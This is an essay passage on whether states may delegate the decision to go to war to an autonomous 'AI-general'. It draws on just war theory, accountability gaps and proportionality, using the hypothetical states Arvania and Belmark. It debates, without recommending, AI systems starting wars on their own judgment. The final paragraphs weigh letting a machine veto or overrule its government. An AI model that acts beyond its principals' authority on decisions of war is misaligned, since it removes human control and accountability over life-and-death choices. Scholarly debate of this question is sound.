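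American law would also need changing. The Constitution's drafters gave Congress the power to "declare" war rather than "make" it, mainly so that a president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. A federal statute lets presidents delegate functions the law gives them, but only to heads of departments and agencies and to Senate-confirmed officials, which excludes software. Congress could write a new statute, and courts rarely strike down a law because Congress has delegated too much, but those laws have given power to people. Deeks says that whether a leader may delegate this decision, and whether he should, are complicated questions, and advises any state that wants such autonomy to check its own law first.

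A deeper difficulty is that consent to a type of war is not consent to every war of that type. An Arvanian member of parliament who votes for a mandate to "defend the east bank" may have an invasion in mind. Three years later, the system predicts that a dam Belmark is building upstream will leave the east bank dry, and it goes to war over the dam. The wording of the mandate covers this war, but the member might have voted against fighting it.

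Supporters could reply that every law has unexpected results. Parliaments accept this in tax and traffic laws. But nobody can undo a war the way a court can refund a tax. Listing the events that permit war in more detail would make the mandate more like a fixed trigger, with the same gaps for an enemy to exploit.

### Who went to war?

Just war theory, the main Western approach to the ethics of war, traditionally requires that a war have a just cause, a right intention, a proper authority and a reasonable chance of success, and that it be proportionate and a last resort. Phillips argues that a war begun by a machine lacks proper authority even if it meets the other requirements.

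In Phillips's example, a state deploys an autonomous system in peacetime to watch for armed groups abroad. The system detects a real and imminent threat, finds that diplomacy can't deal with it, and attacks, sparing civilians and taking prisoners. The humans in the military may receive a notification but have no time to respond. Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?" If the government didn't know that the war was starting, he doubts that the state can be said to have chosen it.

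Phillips considers the reply that the state authorised the machine beforehand. A bolder reply builds on the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's view that robots could become perfect, unbiased enforcers of law. If a war is just in every other way, perhaps it doesn't matter who starts it, and theorists should drop the requirement of authority. Cécile Fabre has argued for dropping it on grounds unrelated to machines.

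Against this, Phillips uses Yitzhak Benbaji's idea that certain groups are entitled to veto a war. One is the society in whose name a state fights. If most Arvanians oppose a war for their own defence, the government may be fighting for private reasons. Another is the people the war is meant to benefit. If Kuwaitis had objected to the war that freed them from Iraq in 1991, their objection would have suggested that the United States was wrong to fight it. An autonomous system leaves neither group a chance to object before the fighting starts.

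Phillips presents the veto as valuable evidence, because people who will live with the results of a war are good at detecting whether it is unjust. A machine might be better at this, which would weaken his objection. A stronger version of the objection, which he does not develop, is that people are entitled to decide what they will kill and die for, even if someone else would decide more wisely. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is right to recommend the operation.

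The principle of right intention raises less serious problems. Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, explains it with a state that has been attacked but fights in order to annex the attacker's land, so its intention doesn't match its official reason. Even if a machine has no intentions, its wars needn't violate the principle, which exists to rule out hidden motives, such as a leader's wish to win an election, that a machine wouldn't have. But the people who wrote its mandate do have intentions, and those could be wrong. A cabinet that wanted to annex land might write a "defensive" mandate broad enough to allow it.

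### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that it is wrong to fight with fully autonomous weapons because a just war requires someone who can accept responsibility for each death, and nobody could fairly answer for what these weapons do. Suppose one deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that it could behave unexpectedly, or the commander, who sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Blaming the machine makes little sense, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who also act by themselves without being fully responsible.

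The usual reply is that commanders remain answerable because they chose to use a weapon they could not fully predict. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a town is to blame for the deaths it causes, even though he did not choose the victims.

This reply works better for an AI-general than for a single weapon. A lieutenant may have had no say in which drones her unit received, but handing over strategy would be a major, deliberate decision that ministers signed. Still, they would be answerable for delegating, which is different from being answerable for the war. A jury might find a minister reckless and still hesitate to treat him like a leader who ordered an invasion, and he may have left office years before the war began.

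Criminal law has a similar gap. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, only people in a position effectively to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime of aggression. A president who has truly given up that control could argue that she no longer fits this definition once the war begins. Prosecutors would answer that she helped prepare the war, but they would have to prove that she knew what she was preparing.

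The state itself would still be responsible. As Phillips notes, the UN's International Law Commission treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own, even when those organs exceed their instructions. If Arvania's armed forces illegally attacked Belmark, Arvania would owe Belmark compensation whether a general or a program had commanded them.

A country could fill much of the gap in responsibility by legally requiring ministers to accept liability for everything the system does, as ship owners do for some oil spills. Sparrow might object that this punishes people for acts they could not control. But a minister who accepts the condition in advance has little reason to complain, and the prospect of prison might make him check the system's test results. Relatives of the dead could hold the minister responsible, but he would not have decided that the war was worth those lives.

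They would also want reasons. Erskine and Miller point out that the world expects a state to justify going to war, and that a government may be unable to explain or defend a decision from an opaque system. They also warn that leaders might treat machines as able to bear responsibility, and so excuse themselves. Summarizing work by Logan, they add that human governments leave records of their deliberations, which investigators can use. The British inquiry into the Iraq War, for instance, published a July 2002 note in which Tony Blair promised George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever."

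A log of an AI system's calculations might not show why the system chose war, even though it could record far more than any cabinet does. Logan therefore proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law to apportion accountability without internal records or certain knowledge of how the system worked. This approach could identify who was answerable for relying on the system, but it would not explain the system's decision.

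### Proportionality over several rounds

Starting a war is proportionate if the good it achieves is worth the harm it does. Roff follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who counts all foreseeable harms against a war but only the goods connected with its just cause in its favour. Stopping an invasion would count, for example, but ending a recession would not.

Roff imagines a state that faces unjust aggression and could fight back using only autonomous weapons. This looks like an easy case, since none of its soldiers would die. But she thinks it looks easy only because we stop counting after the first round. The enemy will respond, and the defender may have to send people after all. If bᵢ and hᵢ are the relevant benefits and the harms in round i, the war is proportionate only if

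P = Σ (bᵢ − hᵢ) ≥ 0

In a hypothetical example, the first round brings a benefit of 50 and a harm of 20, for a total of +30. If using machines makes the enemy so bitter that the second round brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of 60, the total for both rounds falls to −20, and the state should not have fought with machines.

Roff gives two reasons to expect later rounds of conflict to go badly. A state that kills by machine signals to its enemies that their lives are not worth risking a human soldier for, which breeds hatred and makes a settlement harder to reach. Killing by machine also sets off an arms race. She concludes that a state may have to put its own people at risk for its defence to be proportionate, and she accepts that this sounds perverse.

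The evidence for the first reason is thin, and Roff calls her own arguments conjectural. It comes largely from American drone strikes in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, which helped militants to recruit. She also cites research in which 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in a negotiated settlement, while about two-thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction. Her argument assumes that machine warfare would produce the kind of hatred between states that is found in civil wars, and nobody has shown that it would. Phillips replies that every imbalance in war causes resentment, and that a defender with a just cause needn't give much weight to the aggressor's feelings. This reply dismisses the resentment too quickly, because if it prolongs the war, more people die, and those deaths count under Hurka's method whoever is to blame for the resentment.

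Phillips answers the arms race objection by arguing that states that respect the rule of last resort won't fight more often just because fighting has become easier. He expects the states able to build such weapons to be mostly stable democracies with plenty of oversight. That assumption was doubtful in 2021, and China's work on military AI makes it more doubtful now.

Roff was writing about weapons, not a machine in strategic command. An AI-general may well send human soldiers, in which case the enemy could not complain that it faced only robots. It would instead complain that no person had thought the war worth deciding on. It is unclear whether this would cause as much hatred. The point about the arms race applies better to an AI-general. If Arvania's choice leads Belmark to build one too, Arvania should count the harms of any later war between the two systems in its calculation.

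### A perfectly reliable machine

Suppose that Arvania obtained a machine that never started an unjust war, never failed to fight a just one, and never misread its mandate. Several objections would lose their force. No one would have to answer for wrongful wars, because there would be none. People would no longer need a veto to detect injustice. The machine would count the enemy's hatred among a war's harms, as Roff asks, and fight only when the good still outweighed them.

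Her worry about the arms race would remain, because Belmark might copy Arvania and hand its own decisions to a much worse machine. Part of the responsibility gap would also remain. Even just wars kill innocent people, and although a machine could give their families accurate reasons for the decision, there would be no person who had made it and had to live with it.

Even perfect forecasts would not settle how bad an unnecessary war is compared with an invasion, so the machine would also have to be reliable at judging that. It might get this right if there is a correct answer, but if the answer depends on what Arvanians value, somebody has to ask them, and their values may change during the war.

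The claim that people are entitled to decide for themselves would also still hold, but it has a limit. A patient who refuses an operation mostly risks her own life, while Arvanians who insist on making their own decisions about war also risk the lives of people in Belmark, who have a strong claim not to die because of an avoidable mistake. The people in Belmark are better off with the more reliable judge, human or machine.

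Both claims could be met if Arvania went to war only when its government chose to and the machine judged the war just. People would keep the power to refuse, and Belmark's civilians would have protection from a reckless cabinet. The machine could block a war but not begin one, so it would not be an AI-general. The arrangement would fail if Arvanians refused to fight a war they ought to fight, for example to stop a massacre of a minority in their own borderlands. They would then be using a veto they are entitled to at the expense of others, and the case for letting a perfectly reliable machine overrule them would be strongest.
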